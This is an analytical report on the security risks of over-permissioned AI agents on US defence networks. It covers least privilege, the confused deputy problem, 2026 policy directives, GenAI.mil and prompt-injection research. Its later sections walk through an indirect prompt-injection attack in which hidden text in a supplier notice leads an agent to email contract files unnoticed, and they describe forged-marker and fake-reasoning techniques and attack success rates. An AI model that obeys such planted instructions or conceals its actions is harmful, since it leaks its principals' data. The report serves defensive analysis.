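# Over-permissioned AI agents in defence: competitive advantage or liability?

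## What is an over-permissioned AI agent, and how do defence networks limit access?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send messages, run code or change records as well as answer questions. Its permissions are its rights to read, write, send or run something on a computer system, and they determine what it can do with those tools. An agent is over-permissioned when it has more permissions than its current task needs.

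American defence has adopted agents quickly. In May 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, reported that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that eight technology companies have also agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks. A January 2026 strategy memorandum set out the policy behind this, which is to move fast enough to stay ahead of China. Critics answer that anyone who gains control of an agent can reach everything the agent can reach, so the programme could end up giving China information. Judging that claim requires a rough understanding of how an agent works and how the military divides up its secrets.

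### The loop and the login

An AI agent runs the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but in a loop. Software sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, all as text. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a part number in a database. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the job is finished or the software hits a limit. Many agents also keep a memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists this persistence as one of the differences between agents and plain language models, because a document read during one task can influence a different task weeks later.

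The model writes a request rather than opening a database itself, and ordinary software executes that request with the rights of the account it runs under.

Suppose a logistics officer at an air base sets up an agent that checks the stock of spare parts each morning and drafts a list of what to reorder. The agent only needs to read one parts database. But the quickest way to get it running is to let it use the officer's own login, which also opens a mailbox, contract files, several shared drives and the system for placing orders. Most days this makes no difference, because the agent only reads the parts database and writes its list.

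If an adversary gains control of an agent that can only read the parts database, the agent can produce a wrong list, which the officer might miss. With the full login, it can also search the mailbox, copy contract files into an outgoing message or change an order. An agent's reach is everything it could read, change or send if an adversary controlled it. The full login greatly extends that reach, even though the model is the same.

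An agent's permissions, more than its intelligence, determine how much harm it can do. Even a mediocre model can delete records if it has permission to, while a brilliant model confined to one database can expose only that database. Intelligence still matters, because a stronger model may be harder to mislead, though once misled it would probably make fuller use of broad access. A capable model might also find a flaw in the software that enforces its permissions. For planning, though, the cyber security agencies of five allied countries focus on permissions. "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce," they wrote in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in 2026. The guidance, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) co-wrote, also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so putting them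 on secret networks would go well beyond its advice.

Reviewing permissions one at a time can understate what an agent can do. Chu points out that harm often comes from a combination of actions, each of which the agent is permitted to take. For example, the officer's login permits both reading a contract file and sending an email, which together are enough to leak the file.

### Least privilege

The standard remedy, least privilege, is much older than AI. It gives a user or program only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. Under this rule, the supply-planning agent would have its own account, which could only read the parts database and would lapse when the morning's run ended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend giving every agent a distinct identity and the narrowest workable set of rights, and checking the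 agent each time it uses a tool instead of only at start-up.

Organisations break the rule mostly because following it is inconvenient. One person has to request the separate account, another has to approve it, and the access may need to change whenever the officer wants the agent to do something slightly different. The six agencies behind the guidance describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and review that access only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

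The story is not based on a real incident, but its set-up is plausible. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes a GenAI.mil feature that lets staff build agents in plain English and connect them to live departmental datasets. One hypothetical example is a "Smart Procurement" agent.

Breaking the rule is sometimes reasonable. Agents are useful partly because nobody has to specify their steps in advance, but this also makes it hard to list the permissions they will need. If the officer asks why a part is late, the agent may well need to read an email from the supplier to find out.

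### The confused deputy

An adversary can exploit the agent's access without stealing the officer's password, by getting the agent to misuse that access. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a party with few rights tricks a program with many. The name comes from engineer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true" episode from about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

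Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could run it and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record statistics on its use, so engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

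Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. Hardy also observes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone widened the compiler's rights. Similarly, the supply-planning agent is fairly harmless until it receives the officer's login.

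Like the compiler, the agent can be made to use its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. A supplier who can enter a note in the parts database has no access to the officer's mailbox, but the agent does. If the note contains an instruction and the agent follows it, an attack known as prompt injection, the mail system registers a request from the officer's account and carries it out. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because a language model receives the officer's request and the supplier's note in one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input.

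Recent surveys of agent security reach a similar diagnosis. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack in them on agents' use of tools to "principal trust inversion", meaning that the agent gives outside material the trust that belongs to its principal, the person it works for. Only one person classified the papers, so this finding should be treated with some caution. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, place prompt injection in the same class as confused-deputy attacks and list "excessive agency", the granting of unsafe or unauthorised autonomy, as a separate risk. The distinction is useful because the two risks need different remedies. Least privilege limits what a confused agent can do, but does not prevent the confusion. Tymshare's compiler had to be able to write to its statistics file, so a customer could have used the same trick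 to ruin that file even if the engineers had tightly restricted the compiler's other rights. Hardy preferred to replace file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer could then pass the compiler a token for the customer's own output file, but not one for the billing records, because the customer would never have held that token.

### How defence networks divide information

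The military applies a coarse version of least privilege by keeping data of different classification levels on separate networks. The governing order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets three levels according to the damage that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. According to *Network Services*, from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates the military's networks, NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet carries secret data, and JWICS carries top secret data and "sensitive compartmented information". This last category is intelligence divided into compartments, where access to one does not give access to another. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not sensitive enough to be classified but still needs protection.

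Cloud services have a parallel scale of Impact Levels. Level 5 covers CUI, and GenAI.mil started at that level. Level 6 covers data classified up to secret, and Level 7 covers what Federal News Network calls "highly restricted data". The eight companies' agreements concern Levels 6 and 7.

When information has to cross from one network to another, the military uses cross domain solutions, which NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* defines as controlled interfaces between security domains. An access solution lets someone view several networks from one machine without moving data between them. A transfer solution, often called a guard, moves data and inspects it on the way. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) builds one of these guards, and its *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* explains that the filters check data against release rules and reduce the risk of attack from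 content embedded in files. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) allows a crossing only where an essential mission requires it and officials have weighed the need against the risk to every affected system. It also provides for a human reviewer who knows the subject to check data moving from a higher network to a lower one.

These controls make exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, much harder from SIPRNet than from an office laptop. They probably do less to stop harmful text from coming in. Analysts on the secret side need foreign documents and news reports, and a filter that looks for malicious code may not stop a paragraph of plain English. Guards also don't check what moves between folders on the same network. Access there depends on the account's permissions, so an over-permissioned agent can open folders it doesn't need for its task.

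Convenience also weakens the separation between networks. In 2019 Suzanne White, then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said people were treating JWICS as "the daily system" and might stay on it rather than switch back and forth with SIPRNet, according to the Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*.

A system needs an Authorization to Operate (ATO) before it may run on a given network. The system's owner first categorises it by how much harm a breach could do, then selects and implements security controls. An assessor tests the controls, and a designated official either accepts the remaining risk or refuses. Monitoring continues afterwards. The ATO process is the department's main security check, and the one that advocates of speed most want to shorten. However, approval of a system doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed each agent an employee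 later builds on an approved platform, or checked whose login the agent uses.

### Need to know and need to share

Under the rule of need to know, a person must have both a clearance and an official duty that requires the information before reading a secret. The holder of the information is responsible for checking this, according to a government security briefing hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of official documents. In practice the checking can be loose. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) found that Army, Navy and Air Force officials had failed to make sure that approved access forms for the secret network were on file. The opposing rule, need to share, gained ground after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the defence electronics company Mercury, an earlier memo had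 warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools, but the FBI's Radical Fundamentalist unit never saw it. President Obama's 2011 order on classified networks tried to serve both rules. Defense Daily reported that it told agencies to improve sharing and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. AI agents intensify the conflict between the two rules, because an agent that searches every file at once makes sharing much easier but leaves no human holder to check whether the reader needs the information.

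### The liability argument

The critics' case that broad access is a liability can be set out in five steps, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. Agents read material that adversaries can influence. The evidence for this lies in what military agents are connected to, and how much of it comes from emails, web pages, suppliers and foreign documents.
2. Such material can mislead an agent into serving the adversary. Tests of prompt injection bear on this, above all their attack success rates, and so do experiments with data poisoning and incidents outside the laboratory.
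3. The harm a misled agent can do grows with its permissions. The supply-planning example shows the logic, and the record of human insiders who leaked from wide-open systems gives some idea of the scale.
4. Capable adversaries are trying. What matters here is the record of Chinese espionage against American networks and of attempts to steal or copy American models.
5. So beyond some point, extra access helps the adversary more than it helps the owner. Whether agents have reached that point depends on what the access is worth, on what delay would cost, and on how much of the benefit narrower permissions could deliver.

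Steps 1 to 4 could all be true and the conclusion still false. They establish that access brings some harm, but the claim that this harm at some point exceeds the benefit also assumes that harm grows faster than usefulness as permissions widen. That looks right for the supply-planning agent, since the parts database provides nearly all of the value and the mailbox most of the danger. It is less clear for an agent that finds connections across an intelligence agency's holdings, because broad access may be what makes it useful. Such an agent would have vast reach, but it might not be over-permissioned in the strict sense, because its task requires that access.

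## What have US directives on speed changed, and what access do military agents have?

Two memoranda signed in 2026 direct the US military to adopt AI faster. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the department on 9 January, and President Trump signed an order covering all the national security agencies on 5 June. Neither document sets the permissions of any agent, so they don't show on their own that American agents are over-permissioned.

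### The January memorandum

In the strategy memorandum to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells the department to become an "AI-first" force. He writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He doesn't define alignment, but AI researchers use the word to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. On that reading, the department is accepting that some of its AI will misbehave. It would be a stretch to read his statement as a decision to tolerate espionage, even though an agent hijacked by an adversary is misaligned in a loose sense.

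The clauses on security checks are more specific. Hegseth lists data sharing, authorisations to operate (ATOs), testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" hold up AI, and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board, which the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering sets up, may waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The board could probably waive the provision for a knowledgeable human to check data moving from a higher network to a lower one, because it comes from the department's own 2015 policy. The classification levels come from a presidential order, which isn't a statute either, but a board inside one department presumably can't waive it. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers, which makes it hard for outsiders to know which rules still apply to a given system.

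Hegseth also wants faster "cross-domain data access", which means moving data between separate networks, and "rapid ATO reciprocity", in which one organisation accepts another's ATO instead of repeating the assessment. If the Air Force has already tested a document-search agent, the Navy can run it without months of duplicate work. But an official who grants an ATO accepts the risk of a system in a particular setting. An agent that the Air Force assessed for use with maintenance records poses a different risk once the Navy connects it to data on ship movements, even if the software is identical.

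Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, recommends the more cautious approach of giving a "presumption of adequacy" to defined classes of system that meet standard controls. It would combine this with continuous red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would, and a list of excluded systems that includes nuclear command and control. Hegseth names no excluded systems in the unclassified text. CSET also rejects an earlier proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to skip all compliance work before authorisation.

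The data clauses change access to data the most. Each part of the department had 30 days to give the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) a catalogue of its data at every classification level and the ways to access it. Intelligence data gets "parallel treatment". The CDAO may direct the release of any departmental data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines". An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to the Under Secretary within seven days. The Under Secretary can resolve the matter or take it to the Deputy Secretary.

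Under need to know, readers must justify their access to data. Hegseth has shifted part of that burden to the holder, who now needs a reason to withhold the data. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called "data hoarding" a national security risk in a speech the same month. The old test survives in weaker form, because readers must still have a clearance and a "valid purpose", which sounds a lot like need to know. The reference to security guidelines offers less protection than it appears to, because guidelines are mostly non-statutory and the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements.

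Another clause requires the CDAO to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying AI. This leaves less time for testing. It also means the model inside an agent can change every few months while the agent's permissions stay the same, and the new model may not resist an attack that the old one resisted in testing.

In practice the department has been slower. Hegseth said in the January speech that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. It arrived on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing. Grok may have been delayed for other reasons, but at least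 some of the checks Hegseth wanted to speed up evidently still take time.

Two of the memorandum's seven "Pace-Setting Projects" involve agents. Agent Network is for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Enterprise Agents is for office work and is meant to produce a playbook for "rapid and secure" development and deployment. That phrase is the unclassified text's only mention of security in connection with agents, and it applies to the less dangerous of the two projects, even though an agent that helps to plan a campaign would presumably need access to much more of the department's data than one that processes travel claims.

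### Do looser checks lead to broader permissions?

In the memorandum, Hegseth expressly ordered looser checks but left agents' permissions unchanged. An official could comply with every clause and still give each agent its own account with narrow rights. Speeding up an ATO affects how soon a system can run and how carefully anyone examines it beforehand, but not what it can access once it is running.

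However, the memorandum makes broad permissions more likely. It releases data to users, and an agent may well run under a user's login, like the supply-planning agent at the air base. If the CDAO gives the logistics officer access to a contracts database for a valid purpose, such as investigating one late shipment, an agent on the same login can open it too, even though nobody has decided that the agent needs it. The agent may also keep that access after the officer has finished.

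The incentives also favour broad access. Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much staff use it and what it does for the mission, and said future funding would depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Giving an agent access to a mailbox it doesn't need worsens none of these measures, but a team that spends two weeks arranging an account with limited permissions will look slow.

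Hegseth wants catalogues of data and documented interfaces so that outside software can connect easily. This makes it easier to connect an agent to everything, but it could also help with least privilege, because granting access to one dataset at a time is difficult when data sits in unlabelled folders on a shared drive. The department's security staff have also kept writing rules. The online library of the Department of War's chief information officer includes a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI, and new procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

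The memorandum probably encourages over-permissioning without ordering it. The policy documents can't show how much has resulted, because that depends on how staff have set up their agents.

### The president's order of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies and other users of national security systems as well as the military. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff "without delay". Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly bring in new models from several vendors.

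The order also requires the Secretary of War, the intelligence chiefs and the Secretary of Energy to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves" (separately secured parts of a network). This may be the most consequential clause for agents, because a hijacked agent might also be able to reach the shared data from several enclaves. Trump limited the exchanges to uses that the agencies have in common and to what existing legal authorities allow.

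Trump asks for more on testing and security than Hegseth did. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It requires "rigorous" testing to protect the confidentiality and integrity of systems, among other things, and its definition of AI incident response covers adversarial attacks and "data loss or spillage". Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI. Trump also wants agencies to help private companies protect their models from malicious distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

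This is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that lists testing among the blockers. The two are compatible if standard tests replace slow and duplicated ones, which may be what both men intend. Where they conflict, the president's order should prevail.

The 120-day deadline for both the data exchanges and the baseline security practices fell on 3 October. By that date agencies had to start the exchanges but only had to submit the security practices for review before publication, and Trump set no deadline for the review. Shared data could therefore become available before the new rules for protecting it, though the older security rules would still apply until then.

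The order does not mention AI agents or specify what identity or access rights an AI system should have. The word "agents" occurs once, in a standard legal paragraph about people who act for the government. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may go further.

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the order in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the administration is treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off", but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" from NSM-25, the Biden-era memorandum that the order replaces. He has doubts about implementation and about whether anyone trusts this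 White House to carry out a responsible AI policy.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) has the opposite emphasis, describing a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The White House's own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, is closer to the journal's view and says the Biden memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Horowitz seems right about the text, which keeps a serious commitment to testing. But neither reading establishes what a particular agent may open, because Trump left that to the agencies.

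### GenAI.mil and its agents

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and the Department of War promised "intelligent agentic workflows" from the start. James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official at the Pentagon, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, a top official said the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The 1.7 million and 2 million figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, because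 a platform's weekly users can't exceed its total users. Mazol's figure may have been out of date.

Staff build most of the agents in plain English with Agent Designer, which Google announced for unclassified work on 10 March 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War opened the tool to all 3 million personnel and said that the agents could "ingest various data sources", perform multi-step tasks and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment". One suggested use was turning images that contain controlled unclassified information (CUI) into memos.

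The most precise count of agents comes from a Pentagon official who spoke anonymously. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026), staff had built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and had used them in 1.1 million sessions by mid-April. A session is one person using one agent once, and the average was about eleven per agent. Since popular agents can account for thousands of sessions each, most of the 103,000 had probably been used very little. Low use only partly reduces the security risk, because an agent that somebody built in an afternoon and forgot may still have working access to whatever its builder connected it to.

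Other counts are less precise. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a senior official, Glassman, who gave a round figure of 100,000 agents in April. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from 1 May, gives "hundreds of thousands". If that figure is right, either the total had roughly doubled in about two weeks or the department was counting differently. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later page sponsored by Google, gives more than half a million. Google supplies the tool, so it has an obvious interest in a large number.

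The agents' work sounds mundane. The anonymous official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular draft after-action reports and "staff estimates", which set out what an operation would require, and that a human is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. The agents' ATO is for Impact Level 5, which excludes classified material. The official also said the authorisation rests on a framework with "clear operational boundaries", but did not specify them.

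These figures count an agent that only drafts reports from uploaded files the same as one that can search a mailbox and send messages. The half-million figure, even if accurate, is therefore a poor measure of risk.

### Classified networks

The May agreements extend the programme to data classified secret and above. They allow "lawful operational use" of AI from eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract when the agreements were announced, while others were still finalising details.

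AI was already running on these networks before the agreements took full effect. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms that barred the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. Mazol said the same month that the department would spread frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, Harper reports. Special access programmes restrict information beyond the requirements of its classification level, so need-to-know rules are strictest there.

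It isn't clear how much of this involves agents. In its May announcement, the Department of War said AI on the classified networks would synthesise data and help people make decisions, and it mentioned agents only when describing GenAI.mil. A model that summarises secret reports an analyst has selected can leak much less than an agent that searches for the reports itself. The Agent Network project suggests that the department wants agents in operational planning as well, which would be difficult without classified data.

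The Pentagon may also come to rely on AI to set the boundaries between levels of secrecy. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). A small-scale deployment should start within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, the first rulings on whether information is secret and how secret. Specially designated officials have always made those decisions, and it is unclear how much of that role they would keep.

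There is a good case for trying this. The Air Force has described a process with high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could help with mislabelled information and get it to people who need it, including allies. But Wallin warned that an automated system might make mistakes faster, and that an adversary can sometimes piece together a secret from many releases that are each harmless on their own.

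The labels matter for agents because other controls, including the guards between networks and the access rules for folders, rely on them. If ACME marks a secret document as unclassified, agents on GenAI.mil could gain access to it even if their permissions are set correctly. An adversary who could influence ACME could move information without breaking into the network that holds it. Nobody has reported this happening, and the pilot had not begun when Feinberg signed the order. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

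### What the department has not made public

The department has published how many people use its AI and roughly how many agents they have built. The public figures do not show how many agents run under their builder's login and how many have their own accounts, or how many can send messages and change records as well as read data. They also do not show whether anyone reviews an agent's data connections before the builder shares the agent.

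Suppose the logistics officer shares the supply-planning agent with twenty colleagues. If it keeps running with the officer's rights, a colleague can use it to read contract files the colleague isn't allowed to open, much as the Tymshare customer used the compiler. Running it with each colleague's rights prevents that leak, but the agent's access then depends on who is using it, so a hidden instruction that does little under a clerk's account could do much more under a commander's. When the department announced that agents can be shared "for immediate deployment", it didn't say whose rights a shared agent runs with.

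Congress has not learned much more about this access. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had provided no details of the classified-network contracts beyond the fact that they allow "lawful operational use", and asked for their full text by 20 July. Her questions are mostly about surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons and the choice of companies. She also asks how the department tests competing models against each other for accuracy and soundness, but not which data an agent can open or what would happen if an adversary took control of one.

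Some of this secrecy is justified, since a list of which agents can open which systems would help Chinese intelligence. But the department could still publish totals, such as the share of agents that can send data outside their own network, without revealing much. For now, the claim that American military agents are over-permissioned is an inference from how the department has built and rewarded its programme. That inference is reasonable for the unclassified agents, which anyone on the staff can create, but there is much less evidence for the classified networks.

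## How does prompt injection hand an agent's access to an adversary?

To exploit an agent's permissions, an adversary needs a way to direct the agent. Prompt injection provides one, even when the network's software has no flaw, by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Security researchers call it indirect when the instructions arrive in outside material and direct when the user types them.

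### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A conventional database program keeps commands separate from data. If a clerk types a command into the part-name field, a well-written program stores it as a name and never runs it.

A language model receives the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with no separate channel for commands. It computes a likely continuation from the whole sequence. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train the model to give the user's words priority over a document's. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that no software enforces.

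Attackers exploit this by forging the signs a model relies on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful was a fake chain of thought, text written to look like the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also relatively susceptible to text that imitated the markers. Neither trick would work if outside documents reached the model through a separate channel.

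Agents often need to act on what they read, so developers can't solve prompt injection by training models to ignore every instruction in a document. If a supplier writes that a pump now comes only in boxes of ten, the supply-planning agent should change the quantity it suggests. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and the attacker tries to make a harmful instruction look like it does too.

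### One attack, with broad and narrow permissions

Suppose an adversary has broken into the computers of a small company that supplies the air base. The company sends a delivery notice with each shipment, and the parts database stores the notice with the record for the part. The adversary adds a paragraph to one notice that presents forwarding contract files as a routine step in handling deliveries. The paragraph is in white letters on a white background, a trick that Defense News describes, so the officer would see nothing odd when opening the file.

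The next morning the agent starts its run with the officer's full login.

1. The model requests the records of parts that are running low, and the software returns them with the notice. Extracting the text strips out the colour, so the model receives the hidden paragraph as ordinary text.
2. The model treats the paragraph as part of its job and requests the contract files. The officer's account has the right to open them, so the software adds their contents to the model's text.
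3. The model requests an email containing those contents, addressed as the hidden paragraph directs. The account has the right to send mail, so the message goes out.
4. The model finishes its list of parts to reorder, and the officer receives it as usual.

Nothing in this sequence breaks an access rule. The only trace might be a mail log entry that looks like the entry for any other message from the officer.

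Now suppose the agent has its own account, which can only read the parts database. The hidden paragraph may mislead the model just as easily, and the model may still request the contract files. But the account cannot open them or send mail, so the theft fails. The adversary can still spoil the agent's output, for instance by getting it to leave a part off the list, so that aircraft sit waiting for it. That would be a real loss, but the officer has a chance to catch the error.

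The agent's permission to send data is a separate risk from its permission to read it. If the agent could open only the parts database but email anyone, the adversary could make it send out that database, and the stock levels might show which aircraft the base is struggling to keep flying.

A test that recorded only whether the model obeyed the hidden paragraph would give the same result in both runs. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent does what the attacker wanted, has this limitation. It helps estimate how often an agent will be misled, but the damage also depends on what the agent can access.

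### A test with real permissions

Most tests of prompt injection use simplified imitations of tools. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead connected agents to ten sets of working tools, 122 in all, inside a sealed environment. The tools' functions included managing cloud servers, querying databases, sending email and changing files.

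The researchers used a language model to write 100 harmless requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It also added a plausible reason to each malicious request, so that the request would seem to belong to the agent's work. For each harmless request, the researchers randomly chose five malicious ones as injections. This gave 500 attack cases for each model tested in each of two agent designs. A "ReAct" agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, while a "plan-and-execute" agent writes a complete plan first and then follows it.

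| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average attack success rate | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Newer models have replaced all four, and the researchers added no defences, so these are not rates for a well-protected agent in late 2026.

Planning helped three of the four models resist attack, probably because an agent that has already chosen its steps can keep to them when it meets the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that such an agent copes less well with surprises. Attempts to steal data, the most common type of attack in the set, succeeded 86% to 95% of the time against ReAct agents and 72% to 89% against the planners. The models sometimes asked for confirmation before an action that looked irreversible, such as deleting a database, but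 theft was not clearly easier or harder than destruction.

The paper also reports that more capable models did worse in the ReAct design. It attributes this to their skill at following complicated instructions, which extends to an attacker's instructions. That is plausible, and a weaker model may also fail to carry out an attack, just as it fails at ordinary work. But the evidence is thin. It comes from four models, and the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 was under five percentage points and reversed in the planning design. Across the 13 models in the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak, statistically insignificant tendency for more capable models to be harder to fool. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than the model's capability.

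The competition raises a bigger problem for the 90% figure because it also tested GPT-5. There, GPT-5 was among the more robust models, which carried out the harmful action only about 1% to 3% of the time.

The rates differ partly because the competition counted every attempt by hundreds of people, including clumsy first tries, while the privilege study used a small set of attacks designed to be convincing. Zhang and colleagues also give little detail on how they presented the injections to the agents or decided that one had succeeded. Their figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an attack on a military agent would work. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that these models would use powerful permissions on an attacker's behalf when the request fitted their work, and that few refused because the permissions were powerful.

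### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the competition, which ran on a platform owned by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction in a marketing message gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

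Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as upper limits for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they were trying to trigger. A foreign intelligence service would normally have to guess both.

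The success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, as February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level. The rate probably climbed more slowly because attacks succeeded almost at once in some situations and failed all 200 times in others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, and in a restricted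 coding environment every attempt against the same model failed. A single average for a model hides this variation, and an attacker would look for the situations where the model is most vulnerable.

Test results also depend on whether the attacks can change. A fixed test replays previously collected attacks, which developers can train their models to resist, whereas an adaptive attacker watches what fails and tries something else. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared existing and new attacks on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best attack from an existing test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack the institute's testers devised for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

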